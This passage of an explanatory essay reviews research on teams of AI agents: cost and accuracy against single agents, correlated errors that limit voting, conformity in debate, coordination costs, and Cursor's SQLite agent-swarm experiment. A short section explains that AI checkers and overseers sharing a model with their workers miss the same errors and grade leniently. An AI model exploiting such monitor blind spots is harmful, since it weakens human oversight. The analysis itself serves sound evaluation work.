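Teams scored higher, but the all-Sol teams cost about three to six times as much as a single agent with matching instructions. Teams with workers at every stage also took almost four times as long as the single agent, or about three times as long when the orchestrator kept working in the meantime. Working in parallel didn't save time here, although that is the usual argument for it. The single agent finished in two or three minutes, which left little time to save, and the team had to combine its work at the end.

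An orchestrator that had brief instructions and did not have to wait for its workers was faster, at 2.6 minutes, but scored only 55.9. It often acted on partial results or finished before its workers had. A single agent with detailed instructions did better and cost less than half as much. A better prompt may therefore provide some of the apparent benefit of teamwork.

Planning was the best use of workers. Someone had to learn how the old program behaved before writing the new one, and several workers could test different features at once. The orchestrator then wrote the code itself. This approach scored as well as using workers throughout, at half the cost. When the workers ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, the team beat the single agent by a small margin, 2.4 points, and cost only two cents more per task. This comparison is the closest in the study to an equal budget.

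Cheap workers did not help with writing code. When Luna workers wrote the program under a Sol orchestrator, the team scored 56.4, lower than the single Sol agent, and cost more. Adding workers also helped more in planning than in programming and testing. Going from 2 to 16 cheap planners steadily improved the score, because each new planner ran the old program several more times and reported something new. Adding programmers and testers stopped helping after four. They divided the same work into smaller pieces, which the orchestrator then had to fit together.

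For about the cost of one run of the more expensive planning team, the single agent could make three attempts. In the study, two runs of the well-instructed single agent differed by 6.6 points on an average task, so the better of two should score about 3.3 points above the mean, and the best of three about 5 points above it. By this rough estimate, the best of three runs would score about 62.7 at a total cost of $1.14, compared with 63.4 at $1.12 for the planning team. Most of the team's advantage would disappear if something could reliably pick the best of the three programs. But the agents never see the hidden tests, so picking the best would take further work, which the team avoids by delivering a single program.

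The gains also depended on the model. Teams of Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about twice as much as one agent and scored no higher. An orchestrator running Claude Opus 4.7 seldom used its workers when its instructions were brief. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports worse results for pairs of coding agents that share the work. Computer scientist Diyi Yang, the research's senior author, said the best agents lost nearly half their capability in such pairs, and blamed poor social skills rather than poor coding. Samway and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having one orchestrator write or combine the code, which suggests that a software team needs one member responsible for the whole program.

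### Which tasks favour a team

That seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that teams did better without an orchestrator. The results probably differ because of what the agents had to produce. In the financial and programming tasks, workers supplied different parts of one result, and an agent had to combine them. In most of the optimisation tasks, every agent was trying to solve the whole problem, so one agent's discovery was immediately useful to all the others, and an orchestrator only delayed sharing it. The orchestrators also ran different models. Samway and colleagues found that a team's score depended mainly on how capable its orchestrator was, and Qwen3.8-27B may be a poor orchestrator.

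Messages between agents also help in some cases and not in others. The forum helped agents who were all working on the same problem. When Samway and colleagues let their agents send messages during the work, Sol teams did no better and Luna teams scored up to seven points lower. Most of the messages went to the orchestrator, which would have received the workers' reports anyway.

Teams thus have an advantage on two kinds of task. The first kind has largely independent parts and requires more reading or testing than a single agent does well in sequence. The second is a long search in which one agent's partial success gives the others a better starting point. A single agent has the advantage on short tasks with a fixed order of steps, and on work where fitting the pieces together is harder than making them.

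The benefit of a team also depends on the difficulty of the task. Wang and colleagues saw the largest gains where single agents rarely succeeded, while Samway and colleagues generally saw larger gains on easier tasks. Both results make sense if teams help most on tasks of medium difficulty, since very easy tasks leave no room for improvement and agents may have nothing useful to share on very hard ones. The latter happened on a graphics-processor task where almost every attempt scored zero, and separate agents beat the team by about 8%. As models improve, tasks will move through this middle range, so a team that is worth using for a task this year may not be next year.

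### Choosing without a verifier

The analysis of best-of-N assumes a perfect judge. Suppose instead that the judge's ratings have a correlation of ρ with the true quality of the work. If ratings and quality both follow normal distributions, the benefit of choosing shrinks from σ × a(N) to ρ × σ × a(N). In the node example, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 would pick an agent scoring about 67 when choosing from 100 agents, or a team scoring about 86 when choosing from ten teams. Without a useful judge, the user picks at random and gets the average score, which is 52 for agents and 79 for teams.

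On this calculation, the teams' lead grows from 10 points to 27 as the judge gets worse, because separate agents depend more on the judge choosing well. Running many small teams would also lose its advantage over running one large team, and the best team size would simply be the one with the highest mean.

The calculation favors the teams, however, because they use the verifier too. Agents in the forum use the scores attached to posts to tell which solutions are worth copying. Without those scores, a confident but mistaken post could mislead the whole team, and the average of 79 would fall. The results hint at this on two of the 12 tasks, where the official judge graded the work only at the end, although agents could run their own tests. The teams' mean advantages on those tasks were 0.5 and 0.95 standard deviations, both among the four smallest in the study.

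Teams can still help without a running score if the work divides well, as it did for the financial questions. Graders marked those answers afterwards against experts' rubrics, and teams gained more there than on any other benchmark in Kim and colleagues' study. But a user can't treat ten finished answers as ten chances of success, because somebody has to recognise the right one. The agents could vote, but that helps only if they don't all make the same mistake.

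## Are the agents' mistakes independent enough for numbers to help?

Without a verifier, the simplest way to combine several agents' answers is a vote. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when voting helps. His jury theorem covers a question with two possible answers and voters who are each right with the same probability p, independently of one another. As the group grows, the majority's probability of being right rises toward 100% if p is above one half and falls if p is below one half.

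Suppose five agents are each right 70% of the time. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837,

or about 84%, and for 25 agents the majority is right 98% of the time. But if each agent is right only 40% of the time, five agents fall to about 32% and 25 agents to 15%. (With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, provided the wrong votes scatter.)

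Language models are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Copies of one model learned the same things from the same text, so if one copy gets a question wrong, the others probably will too.

### The effective number of agents

Give each agent a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let r be the correlation between any two agents' scores. At r = 0 their errors are independent, and at r = 1 they are always right or wrong together. The average score of n agents then has the variance

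p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)r].

For independent agents the term in square brackets is 1. The effective number of agents is how many independent ones would give the same variance:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.3, 100 agents are worth 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent agents. Ten are already worth 2.7, and no number of agents can be worth more than 1/r, or 3.33. Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview people in clusters, because neighbours tend to give similar answers.

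The effective number measures how much evidence a group supplies, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Two very large groups could both have agents that are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation (r) of about 0.3, but get different results from voting. In the first group, the agents all give the same answer on 30% of the questions and answer independently on the rest. The majority is right on nearly all the independent questions and 70% of the others, or 91% overall. In the second group, each agent is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half. The majority is almost always wrong on the harder half, so it is right only 50% of the time overall, less often than a single agent.

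### The Ringelmann study

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested how the correlation changes as a team of language models grows. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling data, published in 1913, show each person contributing less in a larger group. The study assumes that the correlation in a team of N agents is r = c/N^b, which turns the formula above into

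effective number = N / (1 + c(N − 1)/N^b).

If b is zero, the correlation stays the same however many agents join, and the effective number cannot exceed 1/c. If b is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. With b = 0.25, doubling it takes about 16 times as many agents. The effective number grows in proportion to the team's size only if b is at least 1.

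Most experiments used small models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Others used a larger Qwen model, one trained to reason at length, and Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. Teams of up to 30 agents answered difficult multiple-choice questions from college subjects (MMLU-Hard) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), as well as word problems with numerical answers (GSM-Hard). Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it saw the other agents' answers. In one control it saw only its own earlier answer, and in another it saw answers to unrelated questions.

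Bertalanič and Fortuna apply the law to both the diversity of the answers and the overlap in correctness. They measure diversity as 2^H, where H is the entropy of the team's answers in bits, so eight equally common answers count as eight. Ten agents that give ten different wrong numbers have diverse answers, but they all fail together. On the word problems, thirty Qwen agents that revised alone gave the equivalent of 6.1 different answers, and thirty that debated gave 1.8. But their correctness had correlations of 0.69 and 0.91, so the teams counted as only about 1.4 and 1.1 independent agents. For correctness, b was close to zero in every condition.

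Some of this overlap exists because some questions are hard for every copy, whether or not the copies talk. After an adjustment for question difficulty on MMLU-Hard, the correlation was 0.74 when agents debated, 0.33 when they revised alone and 0.04 when they saw unrelated answers.

Low diversity in the agents' answers does no harm when those answers are right. The reasoning model scored 87% alone on MMLU-Hard, and five copies of it debating gave the equivalent of 1.02 answers, presumably because they mostly agreed on correct ones. But on GPQA, thirty debating agents were unanimously wrong on 48% of the questions.

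A small pilot can estimate the ceiling without the expense of a large team. The user runs teams of two, three and five agents on at least 200 questions, calculates the effective number at each size, and finds the c and b that best fit the three results. This method predicted 1.72 different answers from 30 agents debating the word problems, and the measured value was 1.79. The average error for larger teams was 5.5% with Qwen and 12% with Llama, but 27% for teams of mixed models. A simpler formula that assumes a constant correlation did almost as well for Qwen, with an error of 8.3%. No team had more than 30 agents, so the law is a weak guide to groups of thousands.

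Mixing the three model families was the only change Bertalanič and Fortuna tested that raised the ceiling. The table shows the diversity of answers after debate.

| Task | Fitted ceiling, one model | Fitted ceiling, three models | Measured with 30 agents, one model | Measured with 30 agents, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.18 | 1.86 | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.74 | 2.85 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
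| GPQA Diamond | 1.24 | 1.80 | 1.15 | 1.27 |

The measured gains are smaller than the fitted ceilings suggest, and more diverse teams did not always do better. Weaker members make a team's mistakes more independent, but they also add wrong votes. Mixed teams of 30 got 44.5% of MMLU-Hard right, against 57.9% for teams of Qwen alone, although the mixed teams answered fewer questions.

Letting each agent see fewer peers did not raise the ceiling. If each agent sees k others in each of t rounds, the remaining disagreement is multiplied by roughly (1 − a)^(kt), where a is the chance that an agent adopts the majority answer from any one peer that holds it. Seeing two peers for six rounds therefore has about the same effect as seeing four peers for three rounds, so removing links mainly delays agreement. Bertalanič and Fortuna expect verifiers to raise the ceiling but did not test them.

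### Shared mistakes across different models

How much mixing models helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models on the 71-model leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the 349-model leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

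Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But a tempting wrong answer can still win a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

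Averaging numerical estimates has the same problem, because errors cancel only when some estimates are too high and others too low. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests this on Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unfamiliar quantities. On three of four data sets, averaging 14 or 15 models reduced their bias by at most 4%. If the biases had been independent, averaging would have reduced them by almost three quarters.

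Human crowds may have an advantage over groups of AI models because people's errors seem to be less correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, whereas earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, a group of models with that correlation would be worth at most 1.3 independent forecasters, however large the group, while the limit for people would be between 3 and 10. The comparison is loose, since the human range comes from other research and the three models are no longer the newest.

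Mixing models works best when they are about equally good. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On hard questions, a vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. When the models were similar in ability, combining three different ones scored on average 2.7 points higher than combining three attempts by the best one. Variety is less useful in a vote than in the Hong–Page theorem, because the theorem assumes that problem-solvers always recognise a better solution.

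### How conversation reduces independence

In a multi-agent debate, agents answer separately, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise, often for several rounds. This can correct mistakes. In the Ringelmann study, 8.8% of the agents in teams of ten went from wrong to right on the word problems, and only 0.5% went from right to wrong. But agents that revised alone improved about as much. Teams of 30 scored 10% when they voted on their first answers, 26% after debate, and 28% after solo revision.

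*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with teams of three copies of a small model, using three different models and 2,400 questions. Debate beat an immediate vote by about one percentage point at most. Compared with solo revision, debate raised the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 points. On questions that had divided the agents at first, the three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent agents after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of solo revision.

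Agents that change their answer in a debate have often settled on the new one before writing any reasoning. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. Among those that went on to change their answer, 49% to 65% already gave the new one at this point, compared with 13% to 35% when agents revised alone. Much of the reasoning in a debate transcript may therefore justify a choice the agent had already made, and a reader could mistake it for independent confirmation.

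The answer that most agents start with usually becomes the group's final answer. When two of the three agents agreed at first and the debate ended unanimously, the group chose the original majority answer 73% to 83% of the time. This is a problem when the majority is wrong. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and within three rounds they all agreed on a wrong answer to 23.9% of them. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) explains how a bias in individual agents can combine with conformity to lock a whole group into a biased answer. Mixing different agents made this less likely.

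Mixing models does not prevent early consensus, though. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether computer programs were correct. They were unanimous on 39.5% of the programs before discussion and on 95.2% after a single round, while the majority's accuracy hardly moved, from 91.8% to 92.4%. When judges changed their verdicts, they moved towards the majority they had just seen 96.3% of the time. But conformity was only part of the cause, because unanimity rose about 80% as much when judges took a second look without learning anything about their peers' verdicts. Shu left out programs on which any judge's verdict was unreadable, so these figures come from overlapping sets of 280 to 323 of the 600 programs. The remaining programs were easier than average.

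Disagreement is a useful warning, so losing it matters. Shu's judges were at first wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds they were wrong about 22, all unanimously. Some of the dissent may survive inside the models. *Silent Dissent* (Ni, 2026) examined the internal activity of agents that had given in to a unanimous majority and found that many still represented the fact behind their original answer. That does not prove they still believed it. A simple precaution is to record every agent's answer before it sees any others.

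### When one success is enough

Shared errors do less damage when a verifier picks the answer, because only one agent has to succeed. Suppose nine agents each solve 30% of a set of problems. If they are independent, at least one succeeds on 96% of the problems. If instead they all succeed or all fail together on 30% of the problems (r = 0.3), at least one still succeeds on 76%, while a majority succeeds on only 16%. Best-of-N can therefore work well even with copies of a single model.

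Without a verifier, a group can easily give a wrong answer even when one of its members has found the right one. In one test in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), at least one agent had the right answer to 53.0% of the word problems, but after debate the team's final answer was right on only 20.7%.

Shared failures still limit what a verifier can achieve. In the example with nine agents, adding more could never raise the success rate above 79%, because they all fail on 21% of the problems. Chen measured this limit for 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A perfect verifier choosing among their answers would score 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. Chen also shows that correlations between pairs of models don't determine the limit, since groups with identical correlations can differ in how often every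 member fails. Users therefore have to count the joint failures on a sample of their own tasks.

Multiple-choice tests can hide these failures. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model always picked the right option, but when Chen removed the options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of the questions. With dozens of models and four options, at least one model will usually guess right. Open-ended research has no list of options to guess from. But the limit applies only to choosing among finished answers. Agents that build on each other's partial results, as on Wang and colleagues' forum, may find a solution that none would have found alone.

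### Agents that check each other

Correlation also matters when one agent checks another's work. Suppose that a worker and a checker each misjudge 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, so the checker misses one in ten of the worker's errors. With a correlation of r, the chance that both are wrong is

0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9,

which is about 6% when r is 0.56. The checker then misses six in ten of the worker's errors, although it is as accurate as before.

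In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which response was better in each of 400 pairs. They were 92% accurate on average, but the correlation among them was 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five weaker models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth 3.5 independent judges.

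Strong and weak judges shared few errors with each other. Adding five weak judges to a panel of six strong ones doubled its effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, slightly less than the 93.3% for the majority of just GPT, Claude and Grok. On 300 pairs about safety, where the strong judges were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

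Shared errors also distort the grades that models give each other. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of others, it underrated stronger models and overrated weaker ones. It overrated the weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. An AI overseer built on the same model as its workers could be too lenient for the same reason.

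A different kind of check can help even if it is imperfect. Shu ran a fifth of the available tests on each program and replaced one judge's vote with the result. Doing this before the judges had seen each other's verdicts could correct two wrong decisions, and it never overturned a right one. Doing it after one round of discussion changed no decisions. By then, one vote could have changed the decision on only two programs, and the test results did not change either.

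## How the cost of coordination grows, and what contains it

Agents that make different mistakes can still slow each other down. They wait for one another's results, spend tokens on messages and work from incomplete accounts of what the rest of the group has done. A group that divides its work badly can be slower than one agent, but even hundreds of agents may need little coordination if the parts of the job are nearly independent.

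### Work that has to happen in order

Some steps of a job cannot start until others have finished. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that such steps limit what a computer gains from extra processors, and the same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose a job takes one agent one unit of time, and N agents can share a fraction p of it equally. The remaining 1 − p must happen in sequence, so the group needs (1 − p) + p/N units of time. Its speed-up over one agent, known as Amdahl's law, is

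S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

If 90% of the work can run in parallel, 100 agents need 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time and are about 9.2 times as fast. No number of agents can be more than ten times as fast, because the serial tenth takes as long as before. Going from 100 agents to 1,000 raises the speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9, whereas halving the serial part to 5% would raise it to 16.8 with the original 100. (If a person must approve the result, the time they need belongs to the serial part too.)

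The law assumes that the job stays the same size. Suppose instead that planning and assembly take one hour, and each of 100 agents spends nine hours on its own part. The group finishes in ten hours, while a single agent would need 901, so the group is about 90 times as fast. Large groups therefore suit large jobs, as long as planning and assembly don't grow with the job.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares the speed of teams of up to five agents with the limit Amdahl's law sets. Each team wrote twenty small pieces of software. The researchers varied how many pieces depended on earlier ones and assigned each piece to an agent in advance. On the most parallel tasks, the limit for five agents was 3.6 times the speed of one. Larger teams were generally faster, but most fell short of the limit. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 were not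 significantly below it. On the most serial tasks, teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent on average and were only 1.13 times as fast.

The results were worse when the agents had to divide the work themselves. The median team then worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times when the work was assigned. Agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced each other's finished code, or started on a piece before the code it depended on existed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of assigning work, because the researchers supplied a correct plan. A real orchestrator would need time and tokens to make the plan and might get it wrong.

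### The number of links

If every agent in a group of n can contact every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. A group of 100 has 4,950 pairs and a group of 200 has 19,900, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, used this arithmetic in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, is based partly on this arithmetic and partly on the time newcomers take from people who already know the project. A new copy of an agent needs no general training, but it still has to find out what the others have done.

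A hierarchy needs far fewer links. If ten managers each direct ten of the 100 workers, there are 100 links between workers and managers and ten between the managers and whoever is at the top, or 110 in total. Nobody deals directly with more than eleven others. But a message between workers under different managers has to pass through three intermediaries, and each may delay or shorten it. If all the workers were connected to a single orchestrator instead, the message would pass through only one intermediary, but that orchestrator would have 100 links.

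Agents need not use every link, so the cost also depends on how they communicate. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, studied something like a meeting. Up to eight copies of one model discussed a question for three rounds, and each copy read the whole conversation before adding to it. If every contribution is m tokens long, n agents take 3n turns and read

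m × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (3n − 1)) = m × 3n(3n − 1)/2

tokens of earlier discussion. That is 66m for four agents and 276m for eight. The token cost grew with the square of the team's size in the experiment too.

Accuracy generally followed an inverted U. For models with about 70 billion weights, it rose as the first few agents joined and then fell. For models a tenth of that size, it only fell. Li and colleagues also tested whether longer conversations caused the decline by padding all of them to the same length with neutral text, and the inverted U remained. On abstract algebra, for example, two agents scored 61%, four scored 73% and eight scored 65%. But each subject had only 17 questions, which the teams answered three times, so the fall from four agents to eight amounts to four answers out of 51. The models also date from 2024.

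Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested groups of 1 to 32 agents on eight web applications, such as an online shop. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which they call the optimum. But tokens per agent is a poor measure of efficiency because it can fall while the total rises. If four agents use 10,000 tokens each and eight use 8,000 each, the larger group uses 60% more tokens in total. Total token use did keep rising with group size, and they did not measure whether the applications improved in this part of the study. The results are good evidence that large groups are expensive, but they give no reason to prefer eight agents to four.

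Some of this effort goes into deciding who does what. *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'*, from Tom's Hardware, describes 50 agents that had three hours to develop a colony in the game. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for a single piece of bone meal.

### Information lost between context windows

An agent that has read 100,000 tokens of files might send the orchestrator a 500-token report. The report has to omit nearly everything the agent read, and the orchestrator may not have enough information to request what is missing. AI coordinators, like human ones, therefore have bounded rationality in Simon's sense.

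A larger context window does not remove the limit on attention. In *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping*, the independent researcher Nickson Patel (2026) had an orchestrator answer questions from agents working on separate jobs. With every agent's history in its context window, it answered 60% of questions correctly with three agents and 21% with ten, and its answers often contained material from the wrong job. The ten histories took up only about 3,000 tokens of a window of more than 200,000. Accuracy rose to at least 90% when the software loaded the history of the agent asking the question and only short status summaries of the others. These tests were small and scripted. When real agents asked the questions, the gain was only 17 to 20 percentage points.

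Workers have a similar problem. In a test on 50 tasks, *AOrchestra* (2026) found that subagents did better with a selection from the orchestrator's context than with only an instruction or the entire context. Subagents given only an instruction lacked clues from earlier steps, while those given the entire context had too much irrelevant material. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) notes that splitting work among subagents leaves less in each context window, but the orchestrator must repeat some background in several of them.

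Whether splitting a job is worthwhile depends on how much of it fits into one context window. In *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), language models planned how to divide a network of subtasks among agents and how much of each result to pass on, and a program then simulated how much information would survive. When each agent could hold 16,000 tokens, teams scored 0.725 for quality and a single agent scored 0.423, because the single agent had to compress its notes repeatedly. At 128,000 tokens, the scores were almost equal, at 0.859 for teams and 0.852 for a single agent. Newer models can hold a million tokens, so fewer jobs now need a team to avoid this compression.

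Planning can also break down as the number of subtasks grows. For 500 subtasks, Claude Opus 4.8 arranged 98% of the necessary hand-offs between agents, but for 1,000 it arranged only 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro arranged all of them in both cases, so the limit varies by model. The quality scores depend partly on the simulation's assumed penalty for a missing hand-off. The simulation's overall score, which averages quality, speed and token efficiency, correlated at 0.82 with the quality of real runs, but across only six models.

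### Why a larger group can know more and do worse

A group can also have the information it needs but fail to combine it. In *Flag Game*, a study from NTT Research and Harvard, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) gave each agent a random sixteenth of a country's flag. The agents had to work out which of 28 countries the flag belonged to. They exchanged guesses and reasons in random pairs, and each could remember up to eight messages. Among groups of 4 to 128 copies of GPT-4o, the average share of agents with the right answer was highest in groups of 16.

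Larger groups agreed on a wrong country less often and ended up divided more often. Pavlova and Tanaka attribute this shift to the kinds of pieces a group is likely to contain. If a fraction a of all pieces is of a certain kind, the chance that at least one of N agents receives such a piece is 1 − (1 − a)^N. Suppose that 10% of pieces clearly identify the right country and 2% clearly suggest a wrong one.

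| Group size | Chance that some agent has a decisive piece | Chance that some agent has a misleading piece |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 8% |
| 16 | 81% | 28% |
| 128 | almost 100% | 92% |

A small group often has no decisive piece of information and may agree on a wrong guess. A medium-sized group is likely to have a decisive piece, and the agent that holds it can persuade the others. In a large group, some agents hold decisive pieces and others hold misleading ones. Neither side gives way, and the undecided agents keep hearing both. In the experiment, the largest groups never agreed on a wrong country, but almost 60% of them ended up divided.

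This does not fully explain why accuracy was highest at 16 agents. When Pavlova and Tanaka kept the shares of decisive and misleading pieces fixed, their mathematical model produced no peak in average accuracy. When they used the shares measured in each game, it produced a peak at 32 agents.

Sixteen is not a good group size in general. Each size was tested in only about 40 games, and groups of 4 and 16 agreed on the right country about equally often, in roughly half the games. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about working systems from the game. But the mechanism could plausibly apply elsewhere, because a group that reads more sources will also find more misleading ones. *Silo-Bench* (2026) also found that agents in its 1,620 experiments readily shared information but often failed to combine it. On the most complex tasks, the effort of coordinating cancelled the whole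 gain from working in parallel.

### Nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon's 1962 paper "The Architecture of Complexity" describes a way to limit how much coordination a system needs. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, but the rooms take days to reach a common temperature. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the rooms affect each other only through their average temperatures, so nobody needs to know about individual cubicles in other rooms.

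The equivalent for a group of agents is to put work that needs frequent discussion in the same team and let the teams exchange only summaries. Ten teams of ten have 45 pairs each, and their ten leaders form another 45. That makes 495 pairs, a tenth of the 4,950 in an undivided group. But this helps only if the work can be divided this way. If every agent needs details from every other team, the leaders will become bottlenecks or the agents will work without those details.

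Simon also told a story about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One assembles each watch in a single run, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever the telephone interrupts him. The other builds stable units of ten parts and then combines them, so an interruption destroys at most one unfinished unit. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, the first watchmaker completes a watch on 0.99^1000 of attempts, or about 43 in a million. The second completes a unit on 0.99^10 of attempts, or about nine in ten. For an agent, the interruption could be a full context window or a colleague's conflicting change. Small modules that pass their own tests limit how much work the agent loses.

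Real tasks are rarely fully decomposable. The chapters of a financial report may look independent, but their writers need to use the same currency, terms and rounding. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for when to work in parallel. An orchestrator estimates the length of each part in tokens, since language models predict this better than they predict working time. It splits the work only if

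sum of all parts > longest part + catching up + reconciling,

where catching up means rediscovering what the orchestrator already knew, and reconciling means removing inconsistencies afterwards. Suppose the chapters need 6,000, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000 tokens. One agent has to write 9,000 tokens, and four agents in parallel have to wait for the 6,000-token chapter. Splitting the work therefore saves time only if the extra costs are below 3,000 tokens. SquidAgent reduces them by giving each worker a copy of the orchestrator's conversation and a set of shared conventions. On nine tasks it was on average 2.6 times as fast as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

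### Cursor's SQLite experiment

The most detailed account of keeping coordination manageable in a large group of agents comes from Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools. *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, by Cursor researcher Wilson Lin (July 2026), describes how hundreds of agents rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. They worked from SQLite's 835-page manual, without the original code, the tests or internet access. Cursor scored the results with millions of database queries whose correct answers were known. It had already tried the task with an older design for the group, and it compared that design with a new one using the same models and the same amount of time.

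The agents form a tree. Planners divide the goal into parts, which they may pass to other planners to divide further, until the parts are small enough for workers. Workers never plan, and planners never write code, so the planners' context windows do not fill up with details. Cursor suspects that saving context this way helps more than working in parallel does.

In the old design, planners sometimes built the same component twice because they did not know about each other. Cursor now requires planners to make the design decisions themselves and forbids them to leave the same question to two branches of the tree. Other planners knew about each other but kept undoing each other's changes. Agents now record decisions in shared documents that the code refers to, and a separate agent reconciles contradictions.

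Workers had trouble with merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same part of a file. They tended to overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own, so a neutral agent now combines the two changes. Files that many agents edited had also grown very large, because each agent added a little and none was responsible for the whole. Workers can now flag such a file, and the system blocks further changes until another agent has split it up.

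Agents were also too reluctant to change core code, even when it was wrong. Cursor now lets them change it if they leave a comment explaining why. Any code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and the agents working on that code find the comment and adapt. This is close to Simon's idea, because a change reaches only the parts that depend on it and nobody has to inform the whole group. Cursor also added several kinds of reviewer and a short guide that the agents write for their successors.

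The difference was greatest when xAI's model Grok 4.5 did all the planning and coding.

| Grok 4.5 runs | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | more than 70,000 in about two hours | fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate software packages | 54 | 9 |
| Outcome | Cursor stopped the run | 80% of queries correct after four hours |

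The old group also saved about 70 times as many changes per hour as the new one, with roughly one conflict per change. If the new group kept up a steady pace for four hours, it could have had as many as one conflict for every two changes. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from less unnecessary work, not only from fewer conflicts per change.

Across four combinations of models, the new groups answered 73% to 85% of queries correctly after four hours, compared with 11% to 77% for the old ones. All the new groups later reached 100%. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, the old group eventually did too, but it needed 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 for the new one.

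Costs varied much more than quality. Using GPT-5.5 throughout cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. A cheap model can apparently do most of the writing once a strong planner has settled the difficult questions.

This is Cursor's account of its own product, and Cursor changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which repairs mattered most. SQLite's code is also public, and the models may have seen it in training. The biggest gap is the lack of a graded comparison with a single agent. Cursor ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone but scored those runs only informally and drew no conclusions about their quality. The experiment is strong evidence that a better design can overcome a large group's coordination problems, but it does not show that the group did better than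 one agent would have done with the same money or more time.

### When a central planner helps

A central planner is most useful when many parts have to fit into one product, as in Cursor's database. Someone has to decide where one part ends and the next begins, and agents that decide this separately will often disagree. A planner that also checks the results can stop some errors from spreading, as Kim and colleagues' centralised teams did.

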